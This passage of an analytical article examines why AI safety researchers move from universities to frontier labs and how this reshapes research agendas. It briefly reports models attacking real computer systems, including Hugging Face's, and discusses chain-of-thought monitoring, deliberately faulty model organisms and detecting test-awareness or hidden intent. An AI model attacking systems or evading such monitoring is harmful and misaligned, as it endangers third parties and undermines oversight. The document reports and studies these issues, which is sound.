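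Peer review adds some months at the end of a project, but it is a weaker reason to leave than the wait for money and students, because safety researchers often post their results online before a conference has accepted them. The review delay mainly affects students, who need accepted papers to get their next job.

These delays seem much worse to someone who expects very powerful AI soon. A doctorate makes sense for someone who thinks AI will transform the world in 30 years, but someone who expects that in three would finish too late. OpenAI's statements encourage the shorter view. In a September 2026 post that Fortune covered, the company described how far it had automated its research and acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, while keeping those systems aligned.

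Everyone Field and colleagues interviewed from the labs had thought seriously about AI that improves itself and said that colleagues regularly discussed it. Academics were often more sceptical, and one doctoral student said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another interviewee said that academics worried about losing funding over it. For a researcher who already takes the possibility seriously, this would be a reason to leave the university, apart from any delay.

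It is hard to tell whether the belief or the job comes first. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs, which would suggest that the belief leads to the move. But a former lab employee said that seeing progress from the inside had done a lot to convince people, which would suggest the reverse. More sceptical interviewees noted that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. These accounts could all be true at once, and interviewing each person only once can't separate them.

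The sample is also small and far from random. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Those 25 included only seven current lab employees and nine academics. Some were recruited through contacts from MATS, whose fellows probably take fast AI progress more seriously than most computer scientists do. The interviewees were AI researchers of several kinds, and few of the questions were about careers.

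### Colleagues and mentors

A safety researcher at a university may be the only one in the department, whereas McAleese counted about 40 at Anthropic. At a lab of that size, an interpretability researcher can show a strange result to several other specialists the same day.

Researchers also follow people they already know. When Geoffrey Hinton left the University of Toronto for Google in 2013, two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, went too. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI. In AI safety, many of these connections now form through fellowships such as MATS, where a fellow can spend three months working under a potential colleague. The lab can judge the fellow's ability more reliably than in an interview, and the fellow learns what the job is like.

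This probably matters most for people at the start of their careers, but the evidence is weak. Friends in the same field tend to have similar interests and offers, so they might end up at the same company even if neither influenced the other. A better test would compare applicants a fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group later joined a lab. MATS has the data to do this, at least for the applicants it scored.

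### Public research funding

In January 2026, Congress passed a spending law that gave the NSF $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, down from about $9.1 billion, a cut of between 3% and 4% before inflation. The Trump administration had asked in 2025 for a 57% cut, to $3.9 billion. Because Congress didn't enact that request, departures can't be attributed to a cut of that size.

The proposal may still have had some effect. For most of a year, professors had to decide whether to take on students without knowing if they could pay them. The NSF also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025. An offer from a company would have looked more attractive then, even to someone whose own grant survived.

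The cuts are unlikely to be a major reason AI safety researchers leave universities. Philanthropists have paid for much of the field, and several of the main university groups are in Britain or Canada. The wider movement of AI researchers to industry also began long before 2025. Akcigit and colleagues found it in data that end in 2021. Average real earnings of AI academics fell by 22% over the preceding two decades, partly because students and part-time teachers made up a growing share of them, so the figure doesn't measure what happened to professors' salaries.

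### Reasons to stay

Some people who could work at a lab decide against it. Chandar, at Stanford, and Frazier, at the University of Texas, study the economic and legal effects of AI and don't do technical safety research. They accept that the labs have better tools. According to their article, AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day a person works. But they regard this advantage as part of the problem, because it concentrates knowledge of AI in what they call the "Silicon Tower". Some of their friends and colleagues have already left for the labs. If enough others follow, they argue, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

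A researcher could agree with this argument about what is good for society and still go, because one person's departure makes little difference to the public's stock of expertise, while that person gets all of the extra pay and computing power. Soule gives a more personal reason to stay, that a university lets people work on a question for many years without having to produce a commercial result. That freedom matters less to a safety researcher who thinks only a few years are left to solve the problem, so the people most worried about AI may be the hardest for a university to keep.

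### How far the causes can be separated

A job at a frontier lab brings higher pay, more computing power and access to unreleased models, so someone who accepts it may not know which of them was decisive. The timing of the shift to industry doesn't help much to separate these motives either. Akcigit and colleagues point out that top industry pay took off around 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, and that moves to large companies sped up after 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. But both breakthroughs made researchers more valuable to companies and also made large computers more useful for research.

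High pay may also be weaker evidence about universities than it seems, because some of the $1.5 million gap probably reflects competition between companies. A professor might have moved for much less. Several labs now offer broadly similar computing power and access to advanced models, so they have to outbid each other. If one lab had all the advanced models, it could probably hire many safety researchers for modest salaries, because they would have nowhere else to do the work.

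People who get only some of these benefits provide better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute offers early access to some models but pays far less than a lab, and it was the largest employer in McAleese's count. This suggests that quite a few safety researchers will give up money for access and a public role, although some of its staff may never have had a lab offer. Joint posts such as Dragan's suggest that some professors want a lab's resources but don't want to leave the university, though they usually get company pay too.

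A more direct test would be to give university researchers the computing power that companies offer, but not the salary. In its summary of the payroll study, the Becker Friedman Institute suggests that public computing and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. If a government paid for a large cluster and fewer researchers then left the universities that used it, computing power would look like a major cause. If researchers kept leaving at the same rate, pay or access to the companies' own models would be more likely explanations.

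Pay could explain why safety researchers leave universities, but skilled programmers can also earn a great deal at trading firms or at technology companies that do no safety research. A better explanation for choosing a frontier lab is that researchers want to study the most advanced models alongside others who do the same, and perhaps have more influence over how a company uses those models.

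## Whether a safety researcher does more good inside a lab

Influence over what a company builds is one part of a longer argument for joining a frontier lab. The whole argument has five premises:

1. A few companies are building the AI systems that will decide how well the arrival of powerful AI goes.
2. Researchers have to try out safety methods on those systems.
3. People inside a company can change what it builds.
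4. If a careful person turns the job down, someone less careful will take it.
5. The good that a safety researcher does there outweighs any help the company gets in moving faster or looking more responsible.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the foundation Open Philanthropy in autumn 2025 after almost seven years and went to Anthropic to help write its model spec, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Most of the reasons he gave in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) would also apply to a professor leaving a university. Although he defends the move, he thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He isn't sure that he made the right choice, and one reader commented that the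 essay read like a full justification for turning the job down.

### Whether the work has to happen at a lab

Safety research may matter less than whether governments slow AI development, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. Labs have strong incentives to resist restraint, so someone who puts all their hope in it would probably do more good campaigning from outside. Carlsmith replies that many versions of a slowdown would help only by giving safety researchers more time, so somebody still has to do the research. He adds that a lab can help bring about a slowdown, for example by sharing credible evidence that its own models are dangerous.

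Joe Benton had similar fears but left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join the non-profit METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) is pessimistic about winning political support for a slowdown while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

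Carlsmith and Benton both want evidence of danger made public, but they disagree, mostly about who can do that. A lab's own staff see the evidence first. But a company that warns people about its product can seem to be advertising the product's power, and it can stay quiet when a warning would hurt the company too much. METR has less reason to advertise the product or stay quiet, although it depends on the companies for access.

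Researchers can study many safety methods using open-weight models instead of the newest systems. One exception is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another model read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. This monitoring became harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Tomek Korbak, then on the company's safety staff, investigated why, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which he wrote with Wang and Balesni. An outsider could hardly have done the same work, because the leading companies hide this reasoning from customers.

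Even so, access to the newest models hasn't produced a method researchers trust for much more powerful ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

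Carlsmith thinks nobody has an adequate plan, at Anthropic or anywhere else, so a sceptic who took the previous point as a reason to start again elsewhere with a different kind of AI would not have one either. His own best plan amounts to either getting lucky or using AIs that are not yet superintelligent to solve the problem in a hurry. If AIs will have to do most of the research, the labs are a good place to work on it, because they will have those AIs first.

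Some jobs at a lab matter more than others. Carlsmith considered the objection that his own wouldn't matter much, because most of the danger comes from models that disobey their spec, and better instructions can't help with those. He replied that a model could do great harm while following its instructions, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he had asked for, and that the spec also affects other risks, such as power-seeking people misusing a model. He also thought his background suited the work unusually well, which is a good reason for him to go but has little bearing on whether a machine-learning professor should.

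### What insiders have changed

Safety staff can put a defence into a product, which nobody outside the company can do. Mrinank Sharma, first author of the 2023 sycophancy paper, later led Anthropic's safeguards research team. When he resigned, he wrote to colleagues that his work there had included developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*. An academic could have designed and published a similar defence, then hoped that a company would use it.

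Staff have also influenced their companies' political activity. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

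It is hard to say how much of this the employees caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology, and executives were also facing a political backlash against AI at the time. Curi's account also concerns leading AI researchers in general rather than safety researchers specifically. Those researchers have leverage because companies need them to build the next model and can't easily replace them. A safety researcher who threatens to leave may have less leverage, since the company could probably finish the next model without them.

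Insiders have done worse when safety has been expensive. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI smarter than people. The team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of reporting by the New Yorker. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI, also left, and OpenAI broke up his team.

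Anthropic also removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Many safety researchers chose Anthropic expecting it to be more careful than its competitors.

The successes and failures seem to differ mainly in how much the company had to give up. A company gives up nothing by cancelling a political donation and little by supporting a transparency bill, but a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would have been an enormous sacrifice. Carlsmith more or less predicted this. He lists useful things that a frontier lab could do, such as testing safety methods on its own models and sharing the results, but is wary of any case for joining that relies on Anthropic doing them at a crippling cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes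 he were more confident that it would. So insiders may have the least influence when being careful would hurt the company most, which is also when their influence could matter most.

A possible exception is that both companies took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had attacked real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pausing is expensive, so the companies seem to have put caution first, though the attacks might have forced a pause even at a company with no safety staff. Nolan also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

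On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety employees, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Korbak and colleagues replied in an open letter that they had followed the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Both jobs involved sharing information with outsiders. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while the investigation was under way.

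Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be more careful about whom they talk to, because they don't know exactly what got their colleagues fired. The three also urged OpenAI to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI does so, it will be one of the larger changes safety staff have helped bring about.

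This record comes mostly from news reports, which cover resignations but probably miss more ordinary influence, such as a researcher persuading a manager to delay a launch by two weeks. On the other hand, employees who say they changed a company's policy have an interest in believing they did.

### Dissent by people who left and people who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, helping to make models more capable, though people often describe his departure as a safety researcher's resignation. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise Anthropic's value.

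*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his post had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation in 2024. This may be partly because people still at Anthropic backed him up. Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled much more easily than it can dismiss the person who runs its alignment research.

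Hubinger's reply carried weight because he still worked there, so it counts in favour of staying. It also suggests that Anthropic allows a good deal of public criticism, though not that the criticism changes what the company does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. Public attention to AI risk did rise sharply, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown in the same days. It would be difficult to separate the effect of one resignation from the effect of those calls.

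Employees have also spoken out in large groups. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, not all of them safety researchers, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist was among them, so calling the statement dissent may be too strong. The signatories did not ask their own employers to stop, on the grounds that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

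Staying can also change what a person believes. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted that the race would go on and that the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. This could be a realistic view of what one employee can achieve, but it also suits someone who wants to keep the job. Carlsmith worried about this before he joined Anthropic. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to make sure he could afford to leave, but he would not promise to ignore anything he learned there that made him agree with his new colleagues.

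### Who would take the job instead

Benton describes a dilemma that many safety researchers at AI companies feel they face. If they leave, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they stay, they risk taking part in enormous harm. How far the first concern justifies staying depends on who would replace them. A professor deciding whether to join a company faces the same question about who would otherwise take the job.

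Suppose, with invented numbers, that a professor's safety research would be worth 60 units a year at a university and 100 at a lab, because the lab has more computing power and access to models. If the lab's second choice would have produced 80 units, the lab gains only 20 a year by hiring the professor. The university loses all 60 if nobody replaces the professor.

The field's total output also depends on what the runner-up does instead. The table shows how that total changes if a replacement at the university would do 80% as well as the professor (48 units), and if a runner-up who stays in safety would do 50 units of work at a non-profit.

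| | Runner-up works on safety at a non-profit | Runner-up leaves the field |
|---|---|---|
| University hires a replacement | +58 | +8 |
| Nobody replaces the professor | +10 | −40 |

The same move could therefore do a lot of good or harm, depending on the careers of two people the professor may never have met. The top row is somewhat too optimistic, because the new professor might have been doing useful safety work elsewhere. A leave of absence usually puts the university in the bottom row.

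In the worst case, nobody replaces the professor and the runner-up leaves the field. If $L$ is the yearly value of the professor's work at the lab and $U$ its value at the university, the move then does more good than harm only if

$$L - 0.8L > U, \quad \text{which means} \quad L > 5U.$$

For the move to do more good, the professor's research would have to be worth more than five times as much at the lab as at the university. Someone who believes that safety methods have to be tested on the newest models might well think it would be, but someone whose work runs well on open-weight models probably shouldn't.

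Teaching makes the university's loss larger. If a professor trains one safety researcher a year who would otherwise have done something else, the field loses five researchers when the post stays empty for five years. However, the example assumes that the lab has a single opening. A fast-growing lab might hire everyone above a certain standard. In that case the runner-up also gets a job there, and the professor adds the full 100 units.

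The 80% also measures skill, while the premise is about care. A runner-up might do 95% of the technical work but never object to a launch. If objections sometimes work, that difference could matter more than everything else the researcher contributes. But a company that can easily find competent people who keep quiet has little reason to give in when someone threatens to resign, so a careful researcher may have less leverage when the likely replacement is less careful.

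Replaceability reduces the harm of joining too. If the runner-up for a post would have helped the company just as much, the researcher who takes it hardly speeds the company up. But it would be inconsistent to discount the harm for this reason without also discounting the good.

This reasoning also works only for one person at a time. When someone asked whether it would be better to have less competent people in these jobs, the reply in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* was that this shouldn't be treated only as an individual decision. If career advisers stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community might start to oppose what the labs were doing. A lab that loses its first choice gets someone 80% as good, but if it loses its first 30 choices, it might get someone much worse, or nobody.

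### What the company gets out of it

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at the frontier labs (Bengio, 2026). He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, including "vastly more information and resources" than the public has. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because those efforts can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

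Safety work can help a company release a model. A filter that stops a model from giving advice on biological weapons protects the public, but it also removes a reason to delay the launch. Whether the researcher who builds it has made the world safer depends on what the company would have done otherwise. The filter is almost entirely a benefit if the company would have released the model without it, but if the company would have waited, the researcher has brought the launch forward. Bengio and the people he is writing to probably disagree about which case is more common, and outsiders rarely find out what a company would have done.

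Safety staff can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in October 2026, arguing that AI labs should be run as carefully as a nuclear plant. He said OpenAI's practice of looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

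Robinson's reports presumably told the public things about OpenAI's models that it would not otherwise have known. They also accompanied launches by a company whose culture he came to regard as broken, and readers of a long, careful report might have concluded that the company was careful too. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publicly listing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started there. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did something similar when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify. But few people who notice that a well-known safety researcher has joined a company will read such a statement.

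Carlsmith responds to the larger worry by arguing that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he thinks the AI industry would be worse without it. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at the company, has argued that several competitors don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Carlsmith acknowledges that a fair comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some might be building a rival's models and others running university safety groups. He also concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and leave too few people elsewhere. By McAleese's count, Anthropic had nearly half of the labs' safety researchers.

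Carlsmith doesn't think the answer settles the matter. Employees normally strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so the default assumption should be that working for a harmful company is harmful. But a safety researcher's own work might have the opposite effect, and Carlsmith believes that some of his friends do good at companies he trusts less than Anthropic. One reader objected that he had left out the option of working against such a company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. That is a real alternative for someone with Carlsmith's reputation as a writer, but it would suit an interpretability researcher with no interest in politics less well.

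No safety researcher who stayed at a lab seems to have published a direct reply to Bengio. The nearest equivalents came before his letter. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Christiano thought that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company did what the situation required. Christiano will have more formal power on the board than most researchers do, so his argument supports taking that seat more than it supports joining a research team.

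Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he is recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacks time and people. Researchers who leave a lab could keep building AI systems at LawZero, although they wouldn't have access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models.

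If one researcher accepts Bengio's invitation, the lab will probably hire the next-best candidate. If most of its safety staff accepted, the lab might be unable to replace them, and would then have to either slow down or continue with far fewer people checking its models. The closest precedent is discouraging, because OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team after losing both of the team's leaders in 2024, and kept releasing models. But there was much less public concern about AI then, and most of the company's researchers stayed.

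## How the move changes which questions are studied

Safety researchers who move to a frontier lab take up questions that matter to the company, and those who stay at universities may change their work in response to what the companies do. The second effect could change the field's research agenda more. If people left university safety groups at the general rate for AI academics, about four of the roughly 125 would leave in a year. If one in ten of those who stayed then changed subject, that would be about 12 people, three times as many as had left.

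No study seems to have measured either effect among safety researchers. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of what companies and universities publish, which show how their research agendas differ but not whether moving changed any researcher's agenda.

### What companies and universities publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted only technical work on large-scale accidents and misuse. Of these papers, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms (models with deliberately planted faults), and none was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

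They also tried to predict which subjects the companies would continue to neglect. For each subject, they asked whether studying it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. By these criteria, companies have good reason to study human feedback, because it makes a chatbot both more helpful and less likely to offend. Companies have less reason to study model organisms, because training a deceptive model might alarm the public, and in a lawsuit the experiment could help show that the company had known about a danger.

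Delaney and colleagues' forecast looks wrong for model organisms. Anthropic already had a team building them in 2024, and in December 2025 *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) described how OpenAI's interpretability team compares a model before and after training that makes it misbehave. Delaney and colleagues did not include the values of a company's staff in their analysis, though they noted that Anthropic researchers had pioneered the subject and might continue with it anyway. Some of a lab's agenda may therefore come from the researchers who move there.

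*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. This category is much broader than what the labs' safety teams would call AI safety, since it includes bias, privacy and policy. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share of the authors.

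The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, which usually happen before a product is released, while bias had become a subject studied largely at universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety ones, for words related to eight areas where AI products could cause harm once in use.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
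|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

These areas account for 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect harms in use, but on these figures universities neglect them almost as much. A professor whose work shifted from the university average to the company average would write about two fewer papers per hundred on these subjects.

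Accuracy is an exception, as it is the subject of 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. Excluding accuracy papers, the shares would be about 5% for universities and 3% for companies. Companies' greater focus on accuracy makes commercial sense, because customers complain when a chatbot invents a fact, while the people harmed by misinformation may not be customers.

A keyword search misses papers that use different words. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, and some of those cover persuasion. A company may also study a harm without publishing the results, so the count partly reflects which results pass its internal review.

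The data are also old for this field. Anthropic now has a team that studies how its products affect people, and its *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 users were interviewed about how they use AI and what they fear from it. The company has also released a dataset for outside researchers who study how people use Claude. A new count might find a smaller gap in the study of harms that arise when people use AI, though Anthropic would still choose which data outsiders get.

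### What happens to a mover's own questions

In their first few years at a lab, a researcher might switch from their own question to one a research lead has chosen. The evidence on this covers AI researchers in general. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that people's work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they leave a university for industry. At first sight, this seems to conflict with the results of Strauss and colleagues, who found an average of 78 citations each for the company papers they studied, compared with 22 for the university papers.

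Both findings can be true, because one study follows individual researchers and the other compares employers. Companies hire researchers who are already highly cited, so their papers can outperform the university average even if each recruit does less influential work than before. The move may not have caused that decline, since researchers often get an offer soon after an unusually successful paper, and their next few papers would probably have looked less impressive wherever they worked.

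Researchers can also change subject before they move. Samuel Bowman turned from language technology to safety while still at New York University, but someone who compared his early papers with his recent ones might wrongly credit Anthropic with the change. Other researchers choose a lab because it already works on their question, so their move adds a person to that work without changing what anyone studies.

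### How people who stay adjust

When professors leave for AI companies, the resulting shortage of supervisors would be worst in the subjects the companies hire for, such as interpretability. This effect alone would make university research less like the companies'. Work on interactions between AI systems might then make up a larger share of university research, even if nobody new took it up.

Students' choices probably push the other way, towards topics that AI companies hire for. Suppose a doctoral student could study either how chatbots affect lonely teenagers or a new way to read a model's activations. The chatbot project takes months of interviews and requires ethical approval, and few AI companies hire people to do that work. The activations project could lead to a job at several of them. Since most people with new AI doctorates go into industry, even a student who liked both projects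 equally would have a reason to pick the activations project. This could happen even in a department that had never lost a professor to a company.

Mentors from the labs have a more direct influence, because a fellow with three months to produce a result will usually work on something close to the mentor's research. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. In one of its projects, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) developed a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and the company's interpretability team published the work in *Circuits Updates*. A fellow who later starts a doctorate may continue working on the same question at a university.

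Joint papers are easier to count than mentoring, but the counts again cover AI in general rather than safety research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counted AI preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Papers with both university and company authors rose from 2,528 in 2021 to 6,412 in 2024, but their share stayed roughly flat, going from 20% to 19% of all the preprints and from 30% to 27% of those whose authors' employers were known. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied, perhaps because they looked at only eleven institutions. These figures therefore don't show that the labs' influence on university research has grown, though it may have.

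Labs also publish tools that make some questions much easier to study than others. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Other researchers then built the R-lens, which is more faithful than the J-lens in a model's early layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens. Some positions in a text give noisy readings that spoil the average, so the J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that work badly. Ayonrinde led the project as an Anthropic fellow and released the code with a demonstration on an open-weight model, so a doctoral student can now use the method without Anthropic's help. But improving the J-lens is a quicker way to publish than inventing a rival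 method, so a useful tool can draw researchers towards the lab's approach even when the lab isn't trying to direct them.

Lists of open problems probably work in a similar way. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have suggested areas for others to work on, such as finding out why a model behaved badly in a particular case. A list like this saves a new student months of searching for a question that experts consider worth answering.

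Companies can fund researchers who never leave a university. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, focusing on 2018 to 2022, and looked for company funding in the acknowledgements. The study measures funding rather than moves to companies, so a professor's paper counts as company-funded if it acknowledges a Google grant, and a company employee's paper can count as unfunded if it has no acknowledgements. It also covers AI research in general rather than safety research specifically.

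Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of company-funded papers rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for unfunded papers. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% of the other two groups. The medians are a better guide than these percentages because the threshold for being highly cited depends on the size of the group. It was 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for papers with public or non-profit funding.

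The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity" and a "larger recency bias", but both effects are small. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded work about 2% more than average, and papers with other kinds of funding, or none, favoured their own kind even more. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. These data give little reason to think that company money makes research insular. The higher citation counts could still influence a student who needs citations to get a job.

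Some academics respond by choosing questions that need little computing power. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), who work at a French university and an American medical school, named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after an experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. The scientists who ran that experiment had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction to show how easily false results arise. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Researchers can run an interpretability method on a random network without a frontier lab's computers.

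Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging the quality of research, making sure that others can reproduce it and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This role would suit a statistician better than someone who wants to study when in training a model first shows an unwanted behavior. It would also leave companies to decide which methods are developed, and therefore which ones universities can judge.

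### When much of a subject's staff works for one company

The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts work together. In the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year it had turned towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now works on detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science.

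When a company's research team changes direction, the effect on a subject depends on the share of its researchers on that team. Suppose, for example, that one team employs 30% of a subject's specialists and moves two thirds of its effort to something else. The subject then loses a fifth of its work through a single decision. If the same specialists were spread over 30 universities, some would probably change direction too, but they would be unlikely to do so in the same year. No headcount shows what share of interpretability researchers Anthropic employs.

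The lab teams also influence each other. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems it could solve more directly. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team member Neel Nanda said that one influence on the decision was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. Having two labs work on a subject therefore gives less protection against a narrowing of research than it seems to, if one team's success persuades the other to follow.

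Some researchers at Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, still support the goal of fully understanding neural networks. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image-recognition network had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after later improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

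If Goodfire is right, the labs moved away from full understanding just as it was becoming more realistic, but otherwise Anthropic's researchers have stopped working for years on something that wouldn't have worked. A field can cope with either outcome as long as somebody is still pursuing the other approach. But Goodfire may not stay independent. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with the start-up about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI.

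### Other reasons why agendas change

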